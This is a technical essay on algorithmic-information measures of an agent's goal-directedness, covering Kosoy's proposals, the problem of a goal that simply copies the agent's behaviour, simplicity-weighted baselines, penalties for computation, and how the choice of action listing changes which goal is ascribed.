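If each turn is chosen by a fair coin flip, forty right turns in a row are as likely as any other sequence of forty turns, but they take far fewer bits to describe than a sequence with no pattern. The copying goal, which rewards only doing exactly what the agent did, can therefore be as unlikely as possible to be achieved by chance and still have a short description when the behaviour is regular.

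Suppose an agent makes n choices between two actions and observes nothing. Only the observed policy matches the copying goal, so p is 2^(−n), the smallest value any goal can have. The copying goal is about as long as the policy it copies, so

score(copying goal) ≈ n − K(π).

For patternless behaviour, K(π) is about n and the score is about zero, so the length penalty does its job. For regular behaviour, K(π) hardly changes as n increases, and the score rises by almost one bit with every step. (A baseline that favours short programs avoids this, because it makes a regular policy a likely draw.)

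A reader commented below *PreDCA* that if the baseline is uniform over action sequences, and a person takes more actions than it takes bits to specify their brain, the rule would seem to ascribe to them the goal of acting exactly as that brain does. Someone replied that the condition about bits might be unnecessary, because with N actions available, each further action adds one symbol to the goal's program and divides the probability by N, so the weight grows without limit once N is above 2. But this argument measures program length in symbols, while K is measured in bits. Choosing one of N actions takes log2(N) bits, and the resulting increase in K exactly cancels the effect of the lower probability. Unless the actions follow a pattern that shortens the program, the copying goal gains no weight from further actions, so the reader was right to include the condition.

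The condition isn't enough to put the copying goal first, though. If an agent is perfect by the standard of some simple goal, and no other policy does as well, that goal also has a p of 2^(−n), and the shorter goal ranks first. The copying goal can come first only if the agent falls short of perfect by the standard of any such simple goal.

### Forty steps

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, going left on every fifth step and right on the others, making 32 right moves and 8 left moves. Let the goal "go right as often as possible" take 5 bits and the copying goal, "go right except on every fifth step", take 10.

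About 100 million of the 2^40 possible walks contain at least 32 right moves. That gives "go right" a p of about 0.000091, or 13.4 bits, and a score of 8.4. The copying goal scores 40 − 10 = 30, which is 21.6 bits higher, or odds of about three million to one in its favour.

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal for reading a person's goals out of an AI's model of the world, uses a score like this one. It predicts that a person's irrationalities will show up as lower intelligence, measured by log2(1/p), rather than as exceptions written into the goal. Here the exception adds 5 bits to the goal but raises log2(1/p) by 26.6 bits. The proposal doesn't specify a distribution over policies, and with a uniform one its prediction fails for this agent.

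Now suppose the eight left moves have no pattern. The score of "go right" doesn't change, because it depends only on how many left moves there are. The copying goal has to specify which steps they fall on. There are about 77 million ways to place eight left moves among forty steps, so this takes about 26.2 bits on top of the first 5. The copying goal then scores 40 − 31.2 = 8.8, against 8.4 for "go right".

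### Why patternless errors produce a near-tie

Every walk with at most eight errors satisfies "go right", wherever the errors fall. The more such walks there are, the lower this goal's rarity is compared with that of the copying goal. Only one arrangement of the errors satisfies the copying goal, so its description has to specify which one. The same uncertainty about where the errors are therefore reduces the fit of "go right" and adds to the length of the copying goal.

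The standard measure of that uncertainty is entropy. If a fraction q of the steps are errors, with q below one half, the number of ways to arrange them is about 2^(n·h(q)), where

h(q) = −q·log2(q) − (1−q)·log2(1−q).

For q = 0.2, h(q) is 0.72 bits per step. Including walks with fewer errors multiplies the number of walks by at most 4/3, which adds less than half a bit. If the errors have no pattern, both goals therefore score about n·(1 − h(q)) − K(U), where U is the simple goal. The omitted terms grow only logarithmically with n.

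Those small terms determine which goal scores better. The copying goal's 0.4-bit lead comes entirely from the walks with fewer than eight errors, which the tail probability counts against "go right". But the 26.2 bits don't include the bits needed to specify the number eight in the program. Specifying a number between 0 and 40 can take another 5.4 bits, which would put "go right" ahead by 5 bits.

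The tie also appears without a tail probability. *Agents and Devices* (2018), which infers goals by Bayes' rule, assumes an agent that takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and errs otherwise, and averages over all error rates ε. With two actions per step, a particular walk with eight errors has probability 1/(41 × the number of ways to arrange the errors), or about 31.6 bits of surprise. Under the copying goal, the walk has no errors and the figure is 5.4 bits. Adding the description lengths gives an exact tie at 36.6 bits between "go right" and the copying goal when the errors have no pattern. If the left moves fall on every fifth step, the copying goal's total is only 15.4 bits, so it wins here too.

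Any pattern in the errors shortens the copying goal but doesn't change the length of "go right". Armstrong and Mindermann stress that human errors are mostly systematic deviations from rationality. Methods that assume random noise go wrong when someone repeats the same mistake.

### Agents with more decisions than bits

"Pattern" here means anything that a short enough program can reproduce, whether or not an observer would notice it. If an agent runs a fixed program, its K(π) is no greater than the length of that program, however long the agent runs. Its errors may look random for years, but the program generates all of them, so listing them eventually takes more bits than including the program.

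For an agent with nothing to observe, the copying goal overtakes a simple goal U at roughly the point where

n·h(q) = K(π) − K(U).

An agent might have a shortest description of a billion bits and make one binary decision per second. After about 32 years it would have made more decisions than its description has bits, and the copying goal's score would become positive. The copying goal would outscore the simple goal after about 44 years if the agent departed from the simple goal in a fifth of its decisions, and after about 390 years if it departed in one in a hundred. If it never departed, it would still be ascribed the simple goal.

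Observations shorten this drastically when the baseline draws whole policies, for the same reason that the lamps made "always right" much rarer in the corridor. If the same agent sees the result of a fair coin before each step, there are about 1.07 billion combinations of step and coin results by the 29th step, and the copying goal requires the right action in all of them. It scores about 74 million bits after half a minute.

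The goal "go right" scores lower than a goal that copies the behaviour. Suppose the agent makes five left moves in the 29 steps. A random policy that goes right for the first 19 steps will do at least as well as the agent about half the time, since it makes five left moves on average in the remaining ten. Going right in every history of those 19 steps takes about a million correct choices, so "go right" can score no more than about a million bits.

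### Ways to hold the copying goal back

The obvious remedy is to score a shorter stretch of behaviour. The table shows the results for the agent that goes left on every fifth step. The description lengths are unchanged, and "no preference" keeps its earlier 2 bits.

| Steps scored | "Go right" | Copying goal | "No preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.6 | −5 | −2 |
| 9 | 0.7 | −1 | −2 |
| 10 | −0.8 | 0 | −2 |
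| 40 | 8.4 | 30 | −2 |
| 400 | 110 | 390 | −2 |

"Go right" ranks first only if we score four steps, or between six and nine, and its lead over the runner-up is always less than 2 bits. A short horizon lowers the copying goal's score by discarding the evidence that the agent has any goal. The cutoff also has to be sharp, because giving later steps less value (discounting) makes no difference to the copying goal. Even a late departure from the observed policy still loses some value, so only that policy gets full value.

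Coarser actions describe the whole walk in less detail. Suppose we divide the forty steps into eight blocks of five and record only whether each block went mostly right or mostly left. The agent went mostly right in all eight. If every candidate goal has to be stated in terms of blocks, copying the behaviour now means the same as going right, and the conflict disappears. "Go right" gets 8 bits of rarity and a score of 3. But an agent that went right on all forty steps gets the same score, although it served the goal better. Choosing these blocks also assumes that the left moves don't matter, so if the agent was turning left at every fifth fork to collect a letter, the description leaves that out.

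We could instead count repeated decisions once. If the random policies are rules that see only the position within a five-step cycle, there are 32 of them, however long the walk lasts. Six go right in at least four positions, so "go right" scores −2.6 and the copying goal −5. A longer walk no longer raises the copying goal's score, but "no preference" now scores higher than both, and four hundred steps provide no more evidence than five. This method also requires knowing that the cycle has five steps. If we assumed a seven-step cycle, no rule could reproduce the forty-step walk, so the copying goal would have a p of zero and an infinite score. Even with the right rules, an agent in a varied world may face more distinct situations than its program has bits.

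The last thing we can adjust is the length penalty. *Finding Goals in the World Model* expects that the best weighting of simplicity against intelligence will not be one to one, and suggests finding it through experiments on simple test agents. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) gives a goal of length l the weight 2^(−λl), where λ is an adjustable constant. With this weight, our score would be log2(1/p) − λK(U).

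For the forty-step agent, "go right" does not rank first at any value of λ. It ranks above the copying goal only if λ is above 5.3, and above "no preference" only if λ is below 4.5. As λ rises, the top-ranked goal changes directly from the copying goal to "no preference".

A larger penalty can help when the pattern takes longer to describe. If the copying goal took 20 bits instead of 10, setting λ to 2 would give "go right" 3.4, the copying goal 0 and "no preference" −4 at 40 steps. But at 400 steps, the same λ gives the copying goal 360 and "go right" about 105. Reversing that order would take a λ above 19, which would make "no preference" score highest at 40 steps. The penalty has to grow with the horizon, so experiments on short-lived test agents would give a λ too small for long-lived ones.

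A footnote in *Finding Goals in the World Model* suggests what may be a better approach, which is to reduce the credit for intelligence beyond a certain point, because we know that people are capable but not perfect. This would count against the copying goal, which always makes the agent look perfect. If we simply capped the credit at 13.4 bits, "go right" would win by 8.4 to 3.4 because it is shorter. However, we would need to know how capable the agent is before we knew its goal, and we would have to measure that capability in units that change with the horizon. A cap of 13.4 bits at forty steps would be far too low at four hundred, where "go right" alone gets about 115. Agents that really are perfect would also lose credit they deserved.

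### A bias or part of the goal

The agent may have wanted to turn left on every fifth step, although we have so far treated "go right" as the correct answer. For example, a postal worker might deliberately leave the main corridor at every fifth fork to empty a letterbox. For that worker, "go right except on every fifth step" is an ordinary goal, and the score of 30 is deserved. The score doesn't distinguish this goal from one that merely copies the behaviour, because the same single policy matches both goals and they are about the same length.

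The uniform baseline settles every such case in the same way. It counts a departure as wanted whenever the pattern takes fewer bits to describe than the simple goal loses in rarity. This gives the right answer for the postal worker but the wrong one for a biased shopper. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Over enough purchases, a goal that includes paying more when one's number ends in high digits would outscore the goal of getting good value. When discussing economists' inferences from choices, they write that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean that one wanted to fail.

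Changing the circumstances helps only partly. If we move the letterboxes to every sixth fork and the left turns move with them, we learn that the turns depend on the letterboxes and not on the step count. But the shopper's offers would also change with the digits, and nobody concludes from this that the shopper cares about the digits. Asking people which of their habits they endorse is more direct, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements about their own values can depend even on the order of the questions.

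## Drawing random policies from short programs

Kosoy's alternative to a uniform baseline is to draw policies by generating random programs, which makes regular behaviour much more common than patternless behaviour. This keeps the copying goal's score down, but it also sets a low maximum score for goals that an agent actually pursues. The known ways of raising that maximum require new choices.

### From random bits to random policies

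To draw a policy from the program baseline, we toss a fair coin for each bit and feed the bits to the reference machine that defines description lengths. The machine stops reading once the bits form a complete program, which it can detect if no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. The finished program is the policy. It takes a history and returns an action. Some programs crash, run forever or return something that isn't an action, so we discard those and draw again.

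A program of 20 bits comes up about once in a million draws, and each extra bit halves its chances. Several programs may compute the same policy, so a policy's probability is a sum over all of them, and the shortest one alone guarantees that

ξ(π) ≥ 2^(−K(π)).

Discarding the failed programs only raises the left side. For finite objects, the longer programs add at most a constant factor. *Sets Have Simple Members* (Epstein and Levin, 2011) starts from this standard result.

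In the corridor with ten forks, choosing each turn by coin flip gives every walk a probability of 1/1024. Suppose that the program for "always right" takes 5 bits and the program for a patternless walk takes 14, ten for the turns and four for the instruction to print them. The program baseline gives "always right" a probability of at least 1/32 and a patternless walk about 1/16,000. The random lamps that raised the rarity of "always right" to 2,046 bits make no difference here, because its program can ignore them and still take only 5 bits.

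We can use the earlier divergence bound to see how scores can change when we replace the coin with random programs. If no walk needs more than 14 bits, none becomes more than 16 times less likely, so no goal's score can rise by more than 4 bits. Scores can fall much further. Over a thousand forks, "always right" may still have a program of a few dozen bits, which would reduce its rarity from 1,000 bits to that length.

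### Why copying no longer pays

For every goal, p is at least the probability of the observed policy π₀, so

p ≥ ξ(π₀) ≥ 2^(−K(π₀)),

and the rarity log2(1/p) is at most K(π₀).

Now take a program for the copying goal. We can turn it into a program for the behaviour by adding a few instructions: at each step, try the available actions and take the one that keeps full value within reach. These instructions take a fixed number of bits, c, however complicated the agent is. So K(π₀) is at most the length of the copying goal plus c, and

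score(copying goal) ≤ K(π₀) − K(copying goal) ≤ c.

(The recovered policy may differ from π₀ after departures that π₀ never makes. It still produces the same histories, so it does equally well on every goal and the bound holds.)

The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or how much it observes. For the agent that went left on every fifth step of forty, the copying goal had 30 bits under the coin baseline, but has at most c bits when random policies are drawn from short programs.

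The reply under *PreDCA* that recommended a simplicity prior also predicted that a much simpler goal would now rank first, because the only policies that serve the simple goal better than the agent does would be too complex to have much probability. This prediction often fails, because a policy can serve a simple goal extremely well and still have a short program.

### A ceiling for every goal

Suppose the horizon is finite and a program can calculate expected values exactly under the environment prior ζ. The program can list every possible policy, calculate each one's expected value for a goal U and follow the best. This brute-force search might take longer than the age of the universe, but the program's description length doesn't depend on its running time. The program needs only descriptions of U and ζ and a search loop of c′ bits, so its length is at most about K(U) + K(ζ) + c′.

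The brute-force optimizer does at least as well as the observed agent by the standard of U, so it is one of the matching policies. Therefore

p ≥ 2^(−K(U) − K(ζ) − c′), and score(U) ≤ K(ζ) + c′.

This ceiling applies to every agent and every goal, not just to agents that are themselves brute-force optimizers.

In an example with invented figures, the goal of winning at chess takes 2,000 bits to describe, including the rules. A description of an opponent who moves at random adds 100 bits and the search loop adds 200, so the brute-force player is 2,300 bits long. No player's rarity can therefore exceed 2,300 bits, and the goal of winning can't score more than 300. The shortest description of a grandmaster's brain may run to billions of bits, but nearly all of them add nothing to the score, because a 2,300-bit program plays better. For noughts and crosses, the goal and the brute-force player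 are shorter by the same amount, so the ceiling is still about 300 bits, although chess is far harder.

"No preference" scores −2 bits under every baseline. Under the program baseline, the goal of winning can therefore score at most 302 bits more than "no preference", and 200 of those bits come from the length of a search loop. Under a uniform baseline, this lead has no such limit and grows with every good move.

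A more complicated environment prior raises the ceiling, but for a doubtful reason. If ζ contains a thousand bits about one opponent's habits, every goal can score up to a thousand bits more, whether or not the agent has learned to exploit those habits well. Kosoy's 2023 measures subtract the lengths of both the prior and the goal. For a computable prior, that would lower the ceiling to roughly the length of the search loop.

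### Planners with enormous search bounds

The ceiling assumes that a program can compute ζ. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which contains those measures, avoids this assumption by using a Solomonoff prior over environments. This prior makes worlds with shorter programs more probable, and no program can compute it. The policy that maximizes expected utility under such a prior is called AIXI. AIXI is also uncomputable, so it has no finite program, and its agency on Kosoy's main measure is infinite.

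Even an infinite score may not determine the goal. Kosoy conjectured that if the same AIXI policy is best for two goals, the goals must be locally equivalent, meaning that near each history they differ only by a shift and a change of scale. A reader asked whether one could alter a goal where the best policy never goes, and Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture as stated. If the agent never takes a certain action, we can set the value of everything after that action to zero, and the same policy is still best. Weaker versions may still hold.

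No real agent is AIXI, so the scores of computable agents matter more. Another reader argued in the comments that some of the most goal-directed programs would score low. A planner could pursue a goal by approximating AIXI, with a number n that limits how long it searches. A larger n gives a better approximation. The planner's program consists of a general part of c bits, the goal and n. Even a huge n can have a very short description. The Ackermann function A can be defined in a few lines, but it grows so fast that A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits and A(4, 4) is too large to write out. Setting n to A(k, k) takes only about log2(k) bits beyond the function's definition.

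The reader's argument then splits by the length of the goal that gives the planner its highest score:

- If that goal is no more than c bits shorter than the planner's own goal, we can compare its length directly with the planner's. The score is at most 2c + log2(k).
- If it is shorter than that, build a second planner that pursues this shorter goal with the same search bound. Assuming that the second planner serves the shorter goal at least as well as the first one does, it is a matching policy, and the score is at most c + log2(k).

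With a general part of 200 bits and k = 4, the planner's score is at most about 400 bits, even though no physical computer could complete its search. The assumption about the second planner is only plausible, but it would be odd if the measure worked only because of exceptions to that assumption.

We can avoid that assumption by letting the search bound vary with the goal. If an agent falls even slightly short of the best possible value for some goal, a planner for that goal can do at least as well as the agent with some finite search bound t, because it gets as close to the best value as we like if it searches for long enough. Any program that prints a number at least as large as t gives the planner a sufficient bound, so the goal's score is at most a constant plus the length of the shortest such program. For the score to reach 1,000 bits, t would have to exceed every number that programs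 of nearly 1,000 bits can print, including numbers far larger than A(4, 4).

Computable agents with very high scores exist in this theory, but they are peculiar. In another exchange, about agents with finitely many internal states, Kosoy noted that one can approximate the uncomputable prior with some bits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts. The first thousand bits of this number determine which programs of up to a thousand bits halt, and no program much shorter than a thousand bits can produce them. A policy with these bits written into it could plan better than any short program. Its score would reflect stored facts about which programs halt, which is not what we mean when we say a chess player is trying hard to win.

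Kosoy agreed that the objection about short planners was important and said it was already familiar. Kosoy expected the version without limits on computation to be only a toy model, and said a more realistic one would replace K with a complexity measure that accounts for computational resources.

### Charging for time and memory

Kosoy had already described a complexity of this kind in 2020. It treats a policy as a machine with a finite memory and a circuit that reads each observation, updates the memory and chooses an action. A separate program prints the circuit. The policy then has five costs:

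- the length of the program that prints the circuit;
- the size of the circuit, which measures the time needed for each decision;
- the space the circuit needs, which is the number of bits of memory or the circuit's depth, whichever is larger;
- the time the program takes to print the circuit;
- the memory the program uses while doing so.

For a trained neural network, the last two correspond to the resources used in training, and the second and third to those used in running the trained network. Kosoy takes logarithms of the two times, multiplies each quantity by a coefficient and adds the results. The coefficient of program length is 1, and any of the others may be zero. The baseline then gives each policy a weight of 2 to the power of minus this total.

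The penalty for running time is logarithmic and grows by 1 with each doubling. Trying all 2^100 combinations of 100 bits therefore adds about as much to the total penalty as writing the right 100 bits into the program.

If the goal's complexity is penalized in the same way, the copying goal still gains nothing, because it is about as complex as the policy it copies. Other goals can now do better. For example, checking whether a game of chess has been won takes very little time, while finding winning moves may take a great deal. Kosoy relies on this difference to give capable agents high scores.

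The chess example shows how much depends on the penalty. In this example, checking for a win takes 2^10 steps, and the brute-force player takes 2^400. The observed player is a chess engine with a 50,000-bit program that takes 2^40 steps. For simplicity, only program length and one running time are penalized, and the prior is not. The player with the smaller total penalty sets an upper limit on the score.

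| Price per doubling of time | Cost of the goal | Cost of the brute-force player | Cost of the engine | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,300 | 50,000 | 300 |
| 1 | 2,010 | 2,700 | 50,040 | 690 |
| 10 | 2,100 | 6,300 | 50,400 | 4,200 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 82,300 | 58,000 | 54,000 |

With a computation penalty of 1, even an extremely long search adds only a few hundred bits to the upper limit. The brute-force player has a lower total than the engine until the penalty reaches about 132, and above that the engine's total sets the limit. These are only upper limits, because some other program may play as well as the engine with a lower total. Adding penalties doesn't restore a definite score until someone chooses their sizes.

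Kosoy made two claims about changing the penalties on computing resources, prefaced with "I think" and given without proof. The first is that raising the penalties can lower an agent's measured intelligence by at most a constant. The second is that if no finite machine can match an agent under low penalties, which Kosoy calls perfect goal-directedness, then none can match it under higher ones. Informally, an agent that looks very capable when the penalties are low should still look very capable when they are high. Kosoy also suggested that, if only one resource is penalized, an agent could be measured by the lowest penalty at which it becomes perfectly goal-directed.

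A constant might be enough when the goal and the prior stay the same, because increasing the weight on computation time can't lower the complexity of any matching policy, and it raises the goal's own complexity by a fixed amount. But that amount varies between goals. If one goal takes a thousand steps to evaluate and another takes 2^1000, raising the weight from 0 to 1 adds about 10 bits to the complexity of the first and 1,000 to that of the second. The claim may therefore be true of an agent's overall intelligence even if the ranking of its possible goals changes.

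### Counting the shortest rival or all of them

So far the shortest matching policy has only given a lower bound on p. Kosoy's main measure of agency in 2023 uses its length directly and ignores the other matching policies. Let M be a universal machine, ζ_M the Solomonoff environment prior that it generates, and K(U, M) the length of the shortest program that describes the goal and the machine together. The measure is

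g(π₀) = the maximum over U and M of [ the smallest K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where π′ ranges over the matching policies for U under ζ_M. For a computable agent, g is at most K(π₀) plus a constant, since π₀ is one of its own matching policies. Kosoy reads g as the number of bits in the agent's description that contribute to its agency.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds two variants, both of which use the program baseline:

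g′(π₀) = the maximum over U and M of [ log2(1/p) − K(U, M) ]

g″(π₀) = log2 of the average of 1/p over U and M drawn from a Solomonoff prior.

The score g′ is the best an agent can achieve on any goal after a penalty based on the prior, while g″ combines all the goals instead of choosing the best one.

Up to a constant, both g and g″ are at least g′. For g, if the shortest matching policy has k bits, then p is at least 2^(−k), so log2(1/p) is at most k. This holds for every pair of U and M, and hence for the maximum. For g″, the average includes the term for the best goal, with a weight of about 2^(−K(U, M)), and all the other terms are positive.

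Kosoy left open whether all three are equal up to a constant. If g and g′ can differ by a large amount, they may rank goals differently. Suppose goals A and B are equally long. The shortest matching policy for A has 15 bits, and its other matching policies are too long to add much probability. B has 1,024 matching policies of 20 bits each. Measured by the shortest matching policy, B leads by 5 bits, 20 to 15. But B's 1,024 policies have a total probability of 2^(−10), so measured by total probability, B's rarity is 10 bits and A leads by about 5, with 15.

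The average can differ from the maximum in a similar way. If 1,024 goals each have a length of 12 bits and a rarity of 17, each scores 5, but together they bring g″ to at least 15. An agent could then get a high rating without any single goal standing out.

Kosoy slightly preferred g in 2023 because more was known about it. Computable agents can have arbitrarily high g with g still close to K(π₀), so nearly all of their description contributes to their agency. Kosoy knew that the same agents also score high on g′, but not whether those scores come close to K(π₀).

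### When the two counts agree

If a thousand policies of 20 bits match, a much shorter one matches too, unless the set of matching policies is very unusual. This follows from a theorem that Epstein and Levin proved about finite sets of strings. If the total probability of a set is 2^(−10), which is roughly the total for a thousand policies of 20 bits, the length of its simplest member is at most about 10 bits plus the number of bits of information that the set contains about the halting sequence (the infinite list of which programs halt), up to logarithmic terms.

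Roughly, the idea is to run through the random programs and pick about a thousand outputs, spread evenly over the total probability. A set with a probability of about one in a thousand has a good chance of containing one of them, and ten bits are enough to identify it. If the list is suitably chosen, the only sets of that probability that contain none of the listed outputs are ones that would take special information to construct.

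Such sets do exist mathematically. One example is the set of all 1,000-bit strings that no program shorter than 1,000 bits can print. Most 1,000-bit strings qualify, so the set's total probability is not much lower than the probability of naming the number 1,000, perhaps one in tens of thousands. But listing the set requires knowing which of the shorter programs eventually halt, and Epstein and Levin conclude that no process can generate sets that contain much information of this kind.

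This is reassuring when the environment prior is computable and the horizon is finite. We can then write each policy as a finite table, and a program given the agent's policy, the goal and the prior can work out which tables match. So the set of matching policies contains hardly any more information about halting than those three inputs do. Unless one of the inputs contains a lot of information about halting, the rarity is nearly the same whether we count only the shortest rival or all of them, and the 10-bit gap in the example of goal B shouldn't occur on a large scale.

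The theorem doesn't settle Kosoy's question. The prior ζ_M is uncomputable, so the set of policies that match under it may contain a lot of information about halting programs. The logarithmic terms can also exceed any constant.

Epstein (2019), in *On the Algorithmic Probability of Sets*, extended the result to something closer to a policy. Given a list of n questions with yes-or-no answers, there is a program of about n bits or fewer that answers every possible question and agrees with the list, unless the list contains unusual information about halting programs. The program doesn't need to store the questions, even if they are extremely long.

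Suppose an agent has two actions, and we have recorded thirty of its choices, each made after a complicated history of 1,000 bits. A goal that rewards making exactly these thirty choices may need 30,000 bits, because it has to identify the histories. But some program of about 30 bits makes the same thirty choices, so the goal's rarity is only about 30 bits and its score is close to −30,000. A goal that copies only a sample of the agent's behaviour therefore scores even lower under the program baseline than one that copies the whole policy.

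Penalizing programs for their running time might reopen the question. Epstein and Levin note that results of this kind usually carry over easily when memory is limited, but often don't when time is limited, because some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In a later review of the research programme, Kosoy listed an article by Ali Cataltepe on a way to add time complexity to the formalism, and described the search for suitably economical languages as still very much open. The review doesn't mention whether anyone has determined if g, g′ and g″ are equal.

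## How the listing of actions changes the result

A uniform baseline depends on how someone lists the actions, as the example of walking left and running left showed. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* takes a fixed, finite set of actions as given, so whoever applies the theory has to choose the list, and that choice can determine which goal is ascribed to the agent.

### Three outcomes and twenty buttons

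Suppose an agent makes ten choices, each leading to outcome x, y or z, and it gets x every time. Let the goal "get x" (as many x's as possible) take 9 bits and the goal "avoid z" (as few z's as possible) take 3 bits.

If the agent has one button for each outcome, pressing buttons at random gets x ten times with probability (1/3)^10 (15.8 bits) and avoids z all ten times with probability (2/3)^10 (5.8 bits). "Get x" scores 6.8 and "avoid z" scores 2.8, so "get x" is the goal ascribed to the agent.

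If the machine instead has nine buttons for x, one for y and ten for z, a random press yields x with probability 0.45 and avoids z with probability 0.5. The rarity of "get x" falls to 11.5 bits and its score to 2.5, while the rarity of "avoid z" rises to 10 bits and its score to 7. The highest-scoring goal changes from "get x" to "avoid z", even though the agent still gets ten x's and can bring about exactly the same outcomes as before.

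The table adds two more machines, and "no preference" with its usual 2 bits.

| Buttons for x, y and z | "Get x" | "Avoid z" | "No preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 6.8 | 2.8 | −2 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −2 |
| 9, 1, 10 | 2.5 | 7.0 | −2 |
| 20, 1, 1 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2 |

A single spare button for x is enough to put "avoid z" ahead. With a buttons for x and b buttons for y, the lead of "get x" over "avoid z" after ten choices is

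10·log2(1 + b/a) − 6.

The number of z-buttons doesn't appear, because extra z-buttons make both goals rarer by the same factor. "Get x" wins only if there is more than about half a y-button for every x-button. Duplicates do no harm if every outcome has the same number of them, since a random press then gives each outcome as often as before. (The earlier divergence bound, applied to sequences of outcomes, would allow the move from three buttons to twenty to shift the margin by 33 bits. It actually shifts by 8.5.)

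These goals concern only outcomes. If a candidate goal can also mention buttons, having several buttons for the same outcome raises the scores of goals that copy the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent always presses the same one of the nine x-buttons. Specifying that button takes about 3.2 bits more than naming x, so "press this button" takes 12.2 bits. A random press hits it one time in twenty, so ten presses contribute 43.2 bits. The score is 31, far above the 7 for "avoid z", though the agent may have pressed whichever x-button was nearest.

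### Entropy bonuses and duplicate actions

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into the same problem with entropy bonuses, the extra reward that many of their programs get for keeping their actions unpredictable. The bonus is largest when every listed action is equally likely, so it pulls the program towards the uniform baseline.

In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor tested how duplicate actions affect a standard program that earns an entropy bonus for varying its actions. The program started in one corner of a four-room maze and had 100 steps to reach the opposite corner, up and to the left. Its actions were up, left, down and n copies of "right". With 35 copies, a random choice goes right 92 per cent of the time. As n grew, this program stopped reaching the goal and stayed near its starting point. A version that earned its bonus for varied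 next positions still reached the goal.

Extra actions can also make a program more likely to take one route than another. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, describe a choice between going straight to the end and passing through a state with n equivalent ways to continue. All the paths give the same reward. The program takes the direct route with probability 1/(n + 1), or one time in ten when n is nine.

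A language model's actions are tokens, the words and word fragments from which it builds text, and the list of them is very long. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the probabilities of a model's first token before and after training with a plain entropy bonus. Meaningful tokens had nearly all the probability before training, but afterwards the distribution was almost uniform and many meaningless tokens ranked among the most probable.

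The closest case to ascribing goals comes from robots that infer what people want. They often assume that a person chooses each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If a left and a right route are equally good, the model predicts "left" half the time. If we add two more routes on the right, very similar to the first, the predicted probability of "left" falls to a quarter. Under the model, going left then carries 2 bits of information instead of 1, so the robot draws a stronger conclusion about the person's preferences.

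*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction on 77 people recruited online. With one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. With three similar routes on the right, the standard model predicted that 23 per cent would go left, but 41 per cent did. Their choices were much closer to ignoring the extra routes than to counting each one in full, although only 37 people saw the second version.

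### Finer steps and longer actions

Shortening the time step multiplies the number of choices. Suppose x, y and z are radio stations, and the agent leaves the radio on x for ten minutes. Recording one choice a minute, with one button per station, gives the original scores, and "get x" leads by 4 bits. Recording a choice every two minutes gives only five choices, and "avoid z" leads by 1 bit. With a choice every six seconds, "get x" leads by 94 bits.

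The effect is also large for agents that do only slightly better than chance. Suppose an agent wants to be on the left side of a room and spends six minutes out of ten there. If a random policy picks a side once a minute, it does at least as well 38 per cent of the time, and the agent's rarity is 1.4 bits. If it picks every second, the rarity is about 21 bits, and if it picks ten times a second, about 179. The rarity rises because a random policy that picks more often tends to spend closer to half its time on each side.

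It is reasonable for the score to grow somewhat with the number of choices, because a longer record contains more evidence. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) accept this growth in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, where the maximum of their measure is the sum of the logarithms of the number of actions available at each choice. But a shorter time step adds evidence only if the agent could have chosen differently at each step, and people don't reconsider where to stand ten times a second. The obvious time step is the interval at which the agent can change its mind. Finding that interval requires some knowledge of how the agent works, which a record of its behaviour may not provide.

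Longer actions have the opposite effect. A macro-action is a sequence of simple actions that the agent can choose as one. In the corridor with ten forks, adding "go right to the end" to "left" and "right" gives a random walker three actions to choose from at each fork until it picks the new one. Its chance of making ten right turns rises from 1/1024 to just over one half, because at each fork it is as likely to pick the new action as to go left. The score of "go right" falls from 4 to −5, below that of "no preference".

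A complete set of macro-actions causes less trouble. If we offer every possible pair of turns as one action, drawing a pair uniformly is the same as drawing two single turns uniformly and independently. The baseline changes only if the agent could have observed something useful between the two turns. Baram and colleagues tried such pairs in Atari games. An ordinary learning program often gained nothing from the pairs, while their own program, which treats redundant pairs as a group, did better.

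### Continuous actions

A continuous action has no list of options to count, so a uniform draw depends on the coordinate instead. Suppose an agent that wants a high setting turns a dial, marked from 0 to 1, to 0.9. If the baseline draws the setting uniformly, p, the chance of a setting at least that high, is 0.1. But if the dial controls a car's speed, an engineer might record kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of the speed. If the baseline draws the square uniformly, p is the chance that the square is at least 0.81, which is 0.19. The rarity falls from 3.3 bits to 2.4.

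Low settings are more sensitive to the switch to squares. For an agent that wants a low setting and picks 0.1, the switch doubles the rarity from 3.3 bits to 6.6. If "low setting" takes 6 bits to describe, its score rises from −2.7 to 0.6, which moves it from below "no preference" to above it. This effect has no limit. If the hundredth power of the setting is uniform, a setting of 0.1 has a rarity of 332 bits.

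A change of units does not affect the goal score, because a speed distributed uniformly in metres per second is also uniform in feet per minute. With an entropy bonus, however, changing the unit of a robot's acceleration can change its best policy, and Mohammadpour and colleagues object that it should not. One common method adjusts the weight on the bonus until the entropy reaches a target equal to minus the number of action dimensions. If the only action ranges from −0.005 to 0.005, no policy can reach that target, and the weight grows without limit.

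The size of a range can mislead a program much as the number of buttons does. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an action between −1 and 1. Negative actions lead to a state where some later actions earn a reward, and non-negative actions lead to a state where every later action ends in a penalty. Without the entropy term, the program's learned values favour negative actions. The term biases the comparison towards non-negative actions, because nothing the program does in the bad state matters, so it can act entirely at random there and collect the full entropy bonus.

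### Recoding actions under the program baseline

Duplicate actions affect the program baseline much less. One program can convert button presses into outcomes, and another can pick a button for any desired outcome. Attaching one of these translators to any program for a policy in one listing gives a program for the same behaviour in the other. Relisting the actions can therefore change the margin between two goals about outcomes by at most the combined length of the two translators, however many choices the agent makes.

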